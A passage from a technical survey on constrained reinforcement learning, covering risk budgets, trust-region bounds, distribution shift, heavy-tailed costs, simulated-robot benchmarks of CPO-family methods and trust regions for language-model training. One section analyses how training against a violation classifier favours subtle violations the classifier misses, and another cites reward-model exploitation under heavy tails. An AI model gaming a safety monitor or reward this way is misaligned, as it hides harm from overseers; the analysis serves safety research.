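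The operators know both policies, so they can calculate the probability of unsupported actions and assume that all of them lead to violations. With an upper limit of 4.1% on the old policy's violation rate, a 5% budget leaves about 0.9% for unsupported actions. To allow more, the operators need data from trials of the action. If the old policy takes it in 1% of episodes, 1,000 episodes provide about ten trials, all of which could end in violations. Data from earlier policies may already include such trials. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) combines batches that cover different actions, such as actions 1, 2 and 3 in one batch and 1, 2 and 4 in the next.

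Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one to satisfy their support condition. The optimized policy can then take every action the safe policy takes, but the mixing adds no data about actions the safe policy never takes. Their method remains safe for those actions because β times the safe policy's probability of zero is still zero, so the constrained policy never takes such an action, however good it may be.

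Support can also disappear during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the original model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. A basic training algorithm then steadily raises the expected reward while the probability of a best answer falls almost to zero, even with a KL penalty towards the original model. Data from those later policies would contain hardly any best answers. They propose periodically resetting the penalty's reference to the latest policy. Under a cost budget, these resets bring back the drift that a fixed reference prevents.

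### A cost signal that misses harm

The tests above treat the recorded cost as correct, but often a classifier decides whether an episode contains a violation. If the classifier misses a fixed share m of violations and raises no false alarms, the measured rate is (1 − m) times the true rate. With m = 20%, a policy with a measured rate of 5% has a true rate of 6.25%. To keep the true rate within 5%, the operators need to limit the measured rate to 4%.

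Estimating m, the fraction of violations the classifier misses, requires a sample of violations that people found without the classifier's help. If the classifier misses 20 of 100 such violations, the exact 95% upper limit on m is 28%, which lowers the measured budget to 3.6%. If 3% of episodes contain a violation, people have to review about 3,300 episodes by hand to find 100.

A fixed miss rate is an optimistic assumption, because training against a classifier favours violations that it doesn't catch. Suppose the classifier catches every overt violation and no subtle ones:

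| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overt violations | 3% | 1% |
| Subtle violations | 1% | 9% |
| Measured rate | 3% | 1% |
| True rate | 4% | 10% |
| Share missed | 25% | 90% |

The measured rate falls by two thirds while the true rate more than doubles. Correcting for the old miss rate gives an estimate of only 1.3%. A held-out test that uses the same classifier doesn't help, however many episodes it has.

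A trust region does help. A missed violation is an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than the TV between the episode distributions. Therefore

true rate ≤ measured rate + old rate of missed violations + TV.

Suppose an audit of the old policy finds missed violations in 1% of episodes. A new policy with a measured violation rate of 3% is within the 5% budget if its TV distance from the audited policy is at most 0.01. The update in the table has a TV distance of at least 0.08, so this trust region would have blocked it. The trust region requires smaller steps and a new human audit each time the operators move the reference policy.

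### A world that changes

A trust region limits how far the policy moves, but the bounds also assume that the environment stays the same. If a robot's floor becomes slippery, for example, the bold action might break the rule one time in five instead of one in ten. The violation rate would then double from 3% to 6%, even though the policy has not changed and the KL between the old and new policies is zero.

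A change in inputs has the same effect. Kaur describes a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all inputs in deployment. If the system causes harm only on those inputs, a test that finds no harm, however large, puts no limit on the rate of harm in deployment. Kaur also compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, though the queries represent ordinary use, not deliberate attacks.

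Distributionally robust methods optimise for the worst environment within a chosen distance of the recorded one. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) applies this to finding the rule for whom to treat that does best in the least favourable population within a divergence ρ of the data. For a violation rate, the binary KL gives the worst case directly. To keep the rate within 5% after any shift with KL(changed‖recorded) up to 0.01, a policy needs a rate of at most 2.5% under the recorded conditions, and for shifts up to 0.1, at most 0.27%.

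The KL divergence between old and new episodes is the sum of a policy part and an environment part, so both must fit within the same radius. With a known rate of 3%, the total radius is 0.0057. If the environment may contribute 0.003, only 0.0027 remains for the policy update.

Choosing ρ is the hard part because how far the future will differ cannot be determined from past data. Mandal's version also covers only changes in who arrives, not changes in how the same people respond to treatment. A KL limit in this direction excludes any situation that previously had zero probability, so the guarantee does not cover entirely new kinds of input.

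Mandal also considers the case where only the proportions of known groups can change. The operators then do not need to choose a radius, because a policy that is within the budget for every group is within it for any mixture of them. With 20 kinds of prompt and η = 0.05 divided equally among them, each kind needs at least 117 episodes, even if none contains a violation.

The other response is to measure the risk again. Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating after a shift or tolerating some excess risk, and they point to conformal martingales, which accumulate evidence that the data have changed. The drawback is the harm done before anyone notices the change. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, a monitor needs at least 3,000 episodes on average to establish that a violation rate of 6% is above 5%, and the system breaks the rule about 180 times by then. For a violation rate of 10%, the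 minimum is about 145 episodes.

### Samples that depend on each other

Suppose a machine has a faulty mode in which it breaks the rule at every step. It spends 6% of its time in this mode, in stretches that last 1,000 steps on average. A record of 1,000 consecutive steps has an 88% chance of containing no violations. As in the earlier warehouse example, the exact binomial limit from such a record would be far too low, at 0.3% when the true rate is 6%.

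Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, extend Hoeffding's inequality to systems whose next state depends only on the current one. For costs between 0 and 1, the upper limit becomes

p̂ + √((1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × ln(1/η)/(2n)),

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the system forgets its past. The system must also start in its long-run distribution of states. With λ = 0, this is Hoeffding's bound. With λ = 0.9, the same width takes 19 times as much data. The faulty machine has a λ of about 0.999, and matching 1,000 independent observations takes about 1.9 million steps. The operators also need an upper limit on λ from some other source, since a machine with no faulty mode would produce the same clean record.

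For clustered data, Kaur divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of episodes per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With 50 episodes in each of 20 warehouses and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 episodes carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. This adjustment corrects only the variance, so Kaur recommends modeling the clustering rather than putting the reduced number into the exact binomial formula.

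A disaster can also be far more likely when its steps are dependent than when they are independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which an agent passes each of two milestones with probability 1%. If the attempts are independent, it passes both in two attempts with probability 0.01%. But if a single hidden condition, present in 1% of runs, makes every attempt succeed, the probability is 1%. The average success rates are the same in both cases, so the limit has to hold after every possible history, not just on average.

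### Costs with heavy tails

Hoeffding's inequality needs a known maximum cost. In the severe-state example the maximum is 100,000, so 1,000 episodes give a width of about 3,900 when the true mean is 10. Some costs, such as repair bills, have no natural maximum.

If the variance σ² is finite, the median of means can replace the ordinary average. It splits the episodes into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. One enormous cost can spoil only one group, so the median is far off only if about half the groups are. The probability of that falls exponentially with the number of groups. The table compares standard error bounds for 1,000 episodes at η = 0.05 and at the level that the earlier schedule gives to the 1,000th update:

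| Method | η = 0.05 | η = 0.00000005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, Chebyshev's inequality | 0.14σ | 141σ |
| Median of means | 0.31σ | 0.73σ |
| Gaussian width | 0.08σ | 0.18σ |

For a single test, the median of means is worse than Chebyshev's inequality, but it does better at the small error probabilities that many updates require. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) reports that newer estimators approach the Gaussian width but have to be tuned to their error probability. Operators who lower that probability at each update therefore have to retune the estimator each time.

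All these widths depend on σ, which the operators rarely know. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes that Catoni's estimator, which dampens extreme values, needs the variance even to compute the estimate. Estimating σ from the same data widens the interval. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) relates the widening factor to how much of the variance comes from moderate observations. In the severe-state example, σ is about 1,000, but most samples of 1,000 episodes have zero sample variance. Even with σ known, reducing the Gaussian width to 1 would take about six million episodes.

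*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a quantity has a heavy tail under the old distribution, a trust region on KL(new‖old), however small, still contains distributions with arbitrarily large means. The construction raises the probability of values above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. If the old probability of exceeding t is 1/t², then with c = 10 and t = 100,000 the KL is only 0.0013, and it shrinks towards zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, the same change requires a KL of about c. For light tails in general, the paper proves that the change in the mean goes to zero along with the KL.

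Kwa and colleagues studied learned rewards, where a heavy-tailed error could let a language model's measured reward grow without limit while its answers got no better. One of the two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and the other did too on text from a chatbot. They note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. Bounding a cost in the same way hides how severe it is. With a ceiling of 1,000, the ruinous action would add about 0.1 to the measured cost instead of 10. Capping the likelihood ratio of whole episodes at β avoids this, because the average of a nonnegative cost can then rise to at most β times its old value, whatever the cost's tail. The operators still need a valid upper limit on the old average, and in long episodes the cap leaves very little room to change each action's probability.

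## Experiments in simulated control tasks

The cases above are constructed, so they don't show how often an ordinary training run exceeds its risk budget. Experiments with simulated robots can measure this, because going over budget in a simulator harms nobody and the experimenters can record every excess, though the results depend on which costs they record.

### Final cost and cost during training

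Many papers emphasize the reward and the average cost at the end of training, which don't show whether earlier policies exceeded the risk budget. Suppose a run produces 100 policies under a 5% budget, and the violation rate is 8% for each of the first 40 and 3% for each of the other 60. The final rate is 3% and the average over the run is 5%, so both figures meet the budget even though 40 policies exceeded it.

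Averages over seeds (training runs repeated with different random numbers) can hide failures in the same way. If four seeds end at 3% and one ends at 12%, the average is 4.8%.

Cost regret avoids this cancellation by adding up the excess of only those policies that are over the budget, which gives 40 × 3 = 120 percentage points for the run above. Two policies with violation rates of 65% would give the same total, so it helps to know the violation frequency as well, which is the share of policies over the budget (40% in the first case and 2% in the second).

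Sampling noise inflates both measures. Suppose every policy in a run has a true average cost of 20 against a budget of 25, episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, and each estimate uses 20 episodes. About 23% of the estimates would exceed the budget. After 500 updates, the measured regret would be about 440, although the true regret is zero.

### CPO's first experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in 2017 on a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward by running around a circle, but each step outside a central strip incurs a cost of 1. For the ant, the circle had a radius of 10 and the strip extended 3 units to either side of the centre. In the Gather task, each apple earns a reward of 10 and each bomb incurs a cost of 1. They tested all three robots in Circle and all but the humanoid in Gather, with five seeds for the point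 mass and ten for the other robots.

TRPO, which ignores costs, exceeded the limits, which shows that the budgets restricted what the robots could do. The main comparison was with primal-dual optimization (PDO), which multiplies the cost by an adjustable penalty and subtracts the result from the reward. After each update, PDO raised the penalty by 0.01 times the excess over the budget, or lowered it if the cost was below the budget. Both methods used the same kind of trust region.

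PDO usually ended within the budget but often overshot or undershot it during training. Its penalty adjusts slowly, so with an excess of 5, raising it from 0 to 1 takes 20 updates. In the ant's Circle task, PDO roughly kept to the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. Starting the penalty at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits but could also reduce the reward substantially.

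CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. Its costs stayed close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at the limit in the two with the point mass. The number of episodes per batch may partly explain this precision. The point mass's Gather episodes lasted only 15 steps, so a batch of 50,000 steps contained about 3,300 episodes. If the number of bombs per episode follows a Poisson distribution, the standard error at the budget of 0.1 bombs is about 5% of the budget. The ant had about 200 episodes per batch and a budget of 0.2 bombs, so its standard error by the same calculation is 16% of the budget.

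In four of the five experiments, the main curves plot a shaped cost, which is the true cost plus the safety margin described earlier. CPO constrained this sum, so the curves show how closely it followed its constraint, but not how much of the true budget it used.

A separate comparison did plot the true cost. CPO nearly met the limit without the margin, and adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining excess.

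The results also depended on how Achiam and colleagues estimated cost advantages. For the ant and the humanoid, they gave less weight to costs observed long after an action and relied more on a learned prediction. Without this change, the algorithm greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, a kind of error that CPO's theorem does not cover, and took unsafe steps.

Fixed penalties did much worse. In the ant's Circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of shaped cost produced policies that earned high rewards but incurred very high costs. A penalty of 5 produced policies that kept the cost low but never learned to earn reward. The two-action example had the same kind of abrupt switch, at a penalty of 10.

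### C-TRPO's results task by task

Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. Four tasks reward distance travelled and penalize high speed, and the other four involve navigation with unsafe areas. They trained C-TRPO and nine other algorithms for 10 million steps with five seeds each. C-TRPO and CPO earned similar rewards on nearly every task, but their costs differed:

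| Task | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Hopper Velocity | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| Racecar Circle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point Goal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
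| Point Push | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| Car Button | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO reduced cost regret by 70% to 91% on three of the speed tasks and by 35% on Racecar Circle. On the other three navigation tasks, the two algorithms were within 4% of each other. C-TRPO had higher regret on Humanoid Velocity, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty.

Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as safe at the end of training and CPO as unsafe, based on a combined score over all eight tasks. The plain average of the final costs in their table is 23.3 for C-TRPO and 25.5 for CPO. Results for individual tasks also matter, because low costs on Humanoid Velocity don't make the Car Button robot safer. Measured against 25, which *SB-TRPO* gives as the usual Safety Gymnasium limit, C-TRPO finished over budget on three tasks and CPO on five.

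C-TRPO also had positive regret on every task, although its idealized trust region contains only safe policies. Some of this regret may come from sampling noise and some from initial policies that already exceeded the budget. Errors in the cost predictions also contribute. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to those predictions on Ant Velocity, regret rose with the amount of noise.

They also checked whether the improvement over CPO came only from C-TRPO's recovery rule, which resumes reward optimization only once the cost has fallen to 80% of the budget. Adding this rule to CPO reduced its regret, but C-TRPO without the rule still had less regret than CPO with it. The barrier therefore seems to help even without the recovery rule.

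P3O, a penalty method, had even lower regret on most tasks, including zero on Humanoid Velocity. But it earned much less reward on some of them, such as 0.9 on Racecar Circle, where C-TRPO earned 30.3.

### Training with a budget of zero

SB-TRPO sets the cost budget to zero and tries to approach it while still learning the task. Each update starts by calculating two trust-region steps, one that raises predicted reward as much as possible and one that lowers predicted cost as much as possible. The algorithm then mixes them, giving the reward step the largest share that still achieves a chosen fraction of the best predicted fall in cost. This fraction is 75% in the experiments.

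Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. The mixture has to lower the cost by 1.5, so it consists of one sixth of the reward step and five sixths of the cost step.

With exact gradients and a short enough step, such an update lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. This guarantees progress towards the budget, but the intermediate policies may all exceed it. A line search on sampled data then checks the KL divergence and requires only that the predicted cost does not rise.

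According to *SB-TRPO*, CPO gets stuck when the budget is zero. It first minimizes cost without regard to reward, which produces a policy that does little of the task. Learning the task from there would temporarily raise the cost, which CPO's constraint forbids. The idealized SB-TRPO rule could not leave such a policy either, because the cost is already zero and the rule allows no increase. SB-TRPO's advantage must come from pursuing reward while it reduces cost, which can lead it to a more useful policy with a low cost.

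The experiments used eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, five seeds and 11 other algorithms, all with a cost limit of zero. Training lasted 20 million steps. The paper reports the share of episodes with no violation as well as the usual averages:

| Task | SB-TRPO: reward; clean episodes | CPO: reward; clean episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 0.43; 79% | −1.6; 77% |
| Point Button | 1.9; 47% | −3.2; 76% |
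| Point Goal | 2.4; 68% | −1.5; 86% |
| Car Push | 0.53; 71% | −1.4; 93% |
| Car Circle | 7.5; 99% | 0.96; 99% |
| Car Goal | 2.1; 66% | −0.89; 82% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860; 100% | 880; 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 49; 98% | −3.8; 99% |

CPO earned a negative reward on six of the eight tasks, which supports the claim that it often gets stuck, but it matched SB-TRPO on Hopper Velocity. On four of the navigation tasks, SB-TRPO's higher reward came with clearly more violations than CPO's, and on Point Button more than half of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation. Neither algorithm got close to zero violations on the hardest tasks. If a single violation destroys the robot, SB-TRPO's reward of 1.9 with 47% of episodes free of violations is no more acceptable than CPO's result.

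SB-TRPO differed from the other algorithms in how it estimated gradients as well as in its update rule. It estimated them directly from observed rewards and costs, while the others used learned predictions of future reward and cost. Adding such predictions to SB-TRPO on Point Button raised its reward from 1.9 to 5.0 and its average cost from 15 to 36. Removing them from CPO and C-TRPO had no clear effect. SB-TRPO's lower costs therefore depend partly on estimating gradients without learned predictions.

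### Why CPO's scores differ between papers

Three tasks appear in both sets of Safety Gymnasium experiments. Each cell gives the final reward and the final cost:

| Task and algorithm | Milosevic and colleagues, positive budget | *SB-TRPO*, zero budget |
|---|---|---|
| Point Push, CPO | 0.7; 28.9 | −1.6; 5.8 |
| Point Push, C-TRPO | 0.9; 27.1 | −1.7; 7.8 |
| Point Goal, CPO | 20.4; 28.2 | −1.5; 9.3 |
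| Point Goal, C-TRPO | 20.9; 29.6 | −2.5; 8.7 |
| Hopper Velocity, CPO | 1,696; 25.7 | 880; 0.0 |
| Hopper Velocity, C-TRPO | 1,669; 20.4 | 6.9; 0.0 |

The budget probably explains most of the gap. A robot allowed a cost of about 25 per episode can cut across hazards that a robot with a budget of zero must avoid. Difficulty may add to the gap on the two navigation tasks, because *SB-TRPO* used the versions with the most hazards. Hopper Velocity has no hazards, so it gives a cleaner comparison. CPO's reward there fell by about half when the budget was zero.

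C-TRPO's reward on Hopper Velocity almost disappeared under a budget of zero, but that budget is an unsuitable test of its trust region. The barrier requires a policy with some slack, and no policy has slack under a zero budget because costs cannot be negative. C-TRPO can therefore take only its recovery steps. *SB-TRPO* also reports that C-TRPO had an average cost of exactly zero in this case but a violation in 18% of episodes, which cannot both be true of the same episodes.

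Achiam and colleagues (2017) found that CPO stayed close to its limit, while Milosevic and colleagues describe it as oscillating around the limit with high overshoot. Both descriptions may be accurate. The 2017 curves are averaged over seeds, which smooths out oscillations that occur at different times, and most of them show a shaped cost. The 2017 experiments also used large batches, with 100,000 steps per update for the ant, compared with 20,000 in *SB-TRPO*. A fifth of the data makes sampling errors about 2.2 times as large.

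Rare violations are harder still, as CPO's results in the Canary experiments showed.

### Returning to the budget after a violation

Primal-dual methods remain popular because they need only ordinary gradients, but they still have the delay that caused the simulated ant's cost to spike in the 2017 experiments. *CSPO* adds an immediate correction based on how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters.

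Let g be the predicted excess over the budget and s the length of its gradient. If the cost were linear in the parameters, the shortest change that removed the excess would have length g/s. For an excess of 2, this is 0.5 when s = 4 but 4 when s = 0.5. A fixed penalty on the excess does the opposite, since it pushes harder where the gradient is larger. CSPO therefore adds

αg/s²

to the usual penalty coefficient, where α is the fraction of the excess to remove. Multiplying by the gradient's length gives a correction of size αg/s, as required.

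The extra term is zero unless the predicted cost exceeds the budget, so it does not change which policy within the budget is best. It can shorten a period over the budget but does not guarantee that the policy will never enter one. The convergence result concerns approximate solutions after many updates. Its bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64.

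CSPO doesn't strictly enforce a trust region either. It takes a series of small gradient steps and stops when the estimated KL(new‖old) exceeds a limit. The printed algorithm keeps the step that exceeded the limit, so the new policy can lie outside the region.

*CSPO* reports that its policies return to the budget faster and earn more reward within it than those trained with other primal-dual and penalty methods on navigation and locomotion tasks. It compares recoveries by how long a policy takes to become safe again and how much reward the policy keeps in the meantime. It also records how often violations occur.

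### A direct test of the error probability

None of these four algorithms takes an η as input, so there is no stated probability to compare a violation frequency with. The small batches would also make a probabilistic guarantee difficult. The *SB-TRPO* runs collected 20,000 steps per update, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If each step can cost up to 1, Hoeffding's inequality at η = 0.05 gives a confidence width of 274, eleven times the usual cost limit of 25.

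The Dejavu experiments did have a stated allowance, but it applied to whole runs, and there were too few runs to confirm it.

A direct test would record η, the upper limit on the current cost, the trust-region radius and the measured KL at each update. The experimenters would then measure the new policy's cost on episodes not used in training. They should count updates that take a safe policy over the budget separately from updates that start over the budget and fail to recover, because a combined count would include failures caused by a bad starting policy rather than by the algorithm.

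With η = 0.05 for each of 500 updates, even a valid method could wrongly approve up to 25 policies per run on average. Testing a guarantee for the whole run requires measuring the share of runs with at least one wrong approval. Five seeds without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 45%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% requires 59 independent runs without a failure. The 500 updates within one run don't count as independent trials, because each policy depends on the ones before it.

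Measuring every policy accurately can take many more simulation steps than training. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, estimating their average to within 1 takes about 3,500 episodes. Doing this after each of 500 updates, with 1,000 steps per episode, would take about 170 times as many steps as the 10 million that Milosevic and colleagues used for training.

The test is practical on short tasks. In the point mass's Gather task, estimating a rate of 0.1 bombs per episode to within 0.01 takes about 3,800 episodes, or 58,000 steps at 15 steps per episode. That is slightly more than the 50,000 steps per update used in the 2017 CPO experiments.

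## Calculations and experiments with language models

Episodes for the point mass in the Gather task last 15 steps, while a language model's response can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token is an action, and choosing it only appends it to the text, so the environment adds no randomness. The probability of a response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

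### Why small changes accumulate

Suppose an update makes every token in a response 0.1% more likely, so that no single token's likelihood ratio looks unusual. A two-token response becomes 0.2001% more likely, and a surrogate that adds the per-token changes predicts 0.2%. A 4,096-token response becomes about 60 times as likely, but the surrogate predicts only 5.1 times.

The policy that generates responses can differ from the policy being trained even when their parameters are identical. Li and colleagues explain that developers generate responses with fast inference software and compute gradients with separate training software, which rounds numbers differently. Most of the resulting differences in probability are tiny. But a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a rounding error can change which ones are used and move a token's probability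 from 0.9 to about 0.001. A trust region for a language model has to cover these differences as well as the deliberate update. For a risk budget, the new policy is the updated model as run by the software that serves users.

### The surrogate's error at 4,096 tokens

Li and colleagues bound the surrogate's error for a reward between 0 and 1. A violation counts as 0 or 1, so the same bounds apply to a predicted violation rate. Let T be the number of tokens, and let δ and v be the largest KL(old‖new) and the largest TV between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context.

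In any context, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2v. The two policies' distributions over the text before token t differ in TV by at most (t − 1)v. The surrogate's error at token t is therefore at most 4(t − 1)v², and summing over the T tokens of the response gives 2T(T − 1)v². By Pinsker's inequality, v² is at most δ/2, so the classical bound is T(T − 1)δ. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 10⁻⁴, this bound is 1,677.

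This calculation lets the TV between texts grow to 29, although no TV can exceed 1. Li and colleagues obtain smaller bounds by limiting that shift in other ways:

| Limit on the shift in the text so far | Error bound |
|---|---|
| Token TVs added up without a cap (classical) | 1,677 |
| Token TVs added up, with the total capped at 1 | 114 |
| Pinsker's inequality applied to the accumulated KL | 35 |
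| Sequence KL of 0.01 | 8.2 |
| Sequence TV of 0.05, with v = 0.005 | 4.1 |

The sequence KL is the expected sum of the token KLs over a response. It could be as high as 0.41 if every token KL were at its maximum, so using 0.01 assumes that most tokens change far less. The bound is then 2T√(δ × sequence KL). The bound in the last row is 4Tv × sequence TV, which uses directly measured TVs instead of Pinsker's inequality.

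Another bound weights each token's average TV by how far the remaining text could diverge, so changes near the end add little to the bound. With a sequence KL of 0.01, the bound is at most 5.8.

Li and colleagues call the classical bound vacuous because it exceeds the maximum reward of 1. The bounds of 8.2 and 4.1 are vacuous by the same standard, although they call their guarantee the first non-vacuous one for long responses. With an error bound of 4.1, the theorem guarantees improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1.

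Smaller divergences would make the bounds informative. If the sequence KL stays at 0.01, the KL bound falls from 8.2 to 1 when δ is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. If both shrink in proportion, the bound reaches 1 when δ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the sequence KL is about 0.0012. The TV bound falls to about 1 when v and the sequence TV are both halved. But a bound of 1 still allows an error as large as the whole range of the reward. To predict a violation rate to within one percentage point, the operators would need a δ of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ with a sequence KL of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or a v of about 0.00025 with a sequence TV of 0.0025.

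### What remains of a 5% budget

The surrogate's error can be large even when the policy, and therefore its violation rate, has hardly changed, because the surrogate adds up thousands of small effects that may partly cancel in the true response distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, a sequence KL of 0.01 changes the probability of any event by at most 7.1 percentage points, regardless of the response's length. For the same KL at 4,096 tokens, the bound on the surrogate's error is 8.2, or 820 percentage points.

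The surrogate is therefore worth using for a risk budget only if its error bound is smaller than the sequence TV. With the TV bound above, v must be below 1/(4T), or about 0.00006 at 4,096 tokens. Above that value, the operators do better to ignore the surrogate and add the sequence TV to the old violation rate.

With a sequence KL(old‖new) of 0.01, Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of 7.1 points. This is more than the whole 5% budget, so the inequality would not certify the update even if the old policy never broke the rule. The binary KL bound keeps the new rate within 5% if the old rate is at most 2.2%, which leaves 2.8 points of the budget for the possible change. The exact binomial bound can establish an old rate that low only if the operators see at most 14 violations in 1,000 responses.

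With 30 violations in 1,000, the allowable sequence KL would be about 0.0009, or an average of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per token over 4,096 tokens.

Length matters again if the operators limit each token instead of the whole response. For δ = 10⁻⁴ and no other information:

| Tokens | Classical error bound | Best error bound | Largest change in violation rate (Pinsker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 7.1 points |
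| 1,000 | 100 | 4.2 | 22 points |
| 4,096 | 1,677 | 35 | 45 points |
| 16,384 | 26,842 | 280 | 91 points |

### Why ratio clipping is not a trust region

Most developers train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO) or its variant GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt. PPO replaces the trust region with a rule about likelihood ratios. Once a sampled token's ratio moves outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that training favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

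The probability ratio of one sampled token is a poor measure of how far the distribution has moved. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. When a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, which is inside PPO's clipping range, although 19% of the probability has moved.

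If the likely token begins a refusal, the second change raises the combined chance of all other openings from 1% to 20%. The ratios for those openings would show the increase, since they are on average 20 times as likely as before, but the old policy samples one of them only 1% of the time.

Clipping removes a token's contribution to the gradient but doesn't push the policy back, and updates from other tokens can still move that token's probability because all tokens share the same parameters. PPO also leaves some large ratios unclipped. If a token has a probability of 0.001 under the old policy and 0.9 under the new one, and its response scored badly, PPO multiplies the token's gradient by 900. That is sensible when training caused the increase, but Li and colleagues point out that a routing error can have the same effect. They print the two probabilities in the opposite order, which would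 give a ratio of about 1/900.

### Masking responses and masking tokens

Li and colleagues' Trust Region Masking (TRM) drops a whole response if any token's KL exceeds a threshold, so it rejects long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 90% of 1,000-token responses pass, but only about 20% of 16,000-token responses do. Li and colleagues also propose versions that test an average over the response instead, but these have weaker guarantees.

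They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. PPO's clipping made training less stable, while masking kept it stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the maximum token KL or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average failed separately but worked together. The maximum of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the calculations above. If only that limit is known, the best error bound at 4,096 tokens is about 2,600. An average of 0.001 allows a sequence KL of about 4, thousands of times the limit in the running example. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why training stayed stable.

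Qi and colleagues keep the response and test each token. Their method, DPPO, blocks a token's update if it would move the new policy further from the old one and the estimated divergence between their next-token distributions is already over a limit. Storing the full distributions would take too much memory, so DPPO estimates the divergence either from the sampled token's probabilities alone (the binary version) or by also tracking the 20 most likely tokens.

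Both estimates are lower bounds on the true divergence, because merging outcomes never increases it. A guarantee would need an upper bound. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.3 while the remaining 0.7 moves from one alternative to another, the true TV is 0.7 but the binary estimate is zero.

DPPO works well as a training heuristic. Qi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve. A stable algorithm should approach a perfect score on such problems, and DPPO did. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates. DPPO also collapsed when it measured divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of from the policy that generated the responses.

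A further test traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates, those that lowered the probability of a token in a badly scored response by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized training, but blocking only those that lowered the probability by more than 0.8 did not.

DPPO also learned faster and more stably than GRPO in five larger experiments. It reached higher rewards in two others, which used a learned reward model.

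Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a token's limit should depend on its position, because an early change alters the context of every later token. Their method, CPPO, starts with a TV limit of 0.15 for most models and relaxes it steadily to about 0.19 at the end of the response. It also keeps a running budget, which lowers the next token's limit if earlier tokens have diverged by more than a set amount on average. With a permitted average of 0.015, ten opening tokens that each diverge by 0.025 reduce the next token's limit from 0.15 to about 0.05.

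Mao and colleagues prove that the running budget tightens the bound on the surrogate's error. With these settings, 8,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the bound falls eightfold, from 2.9 million to 360,000, but is still vacuous. The theorem assumes that every response stays within the limits, but the algorithm only drops gradient terms for tokens that exceed them. For untuned base models, the permitted average rises, up to a cap, when a response diverges more.

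Their experiments compare all of these methods on three years of a mathematics competition, AIME. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| TRM, maximum KL | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM, average KL | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

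CPPO scores highest on all four models. Its lead over DPPO is largest on the 30-billion-parameter model, the only one with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. The maximum-KL version of TRM did worst on that model. Its bias against long responses may be part of the reason, and routing errors may also contribute, since this is the only mixture-of-experts model of the four. Randomly reassigning CPPO's limits to different positions lowered its score, which supports the argument about early tokens.

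The smaller differences are less convincing because the table reports each method's best checkpoint on the competition problems, without error bars. One percentage point is also less than one of the 90 problems.

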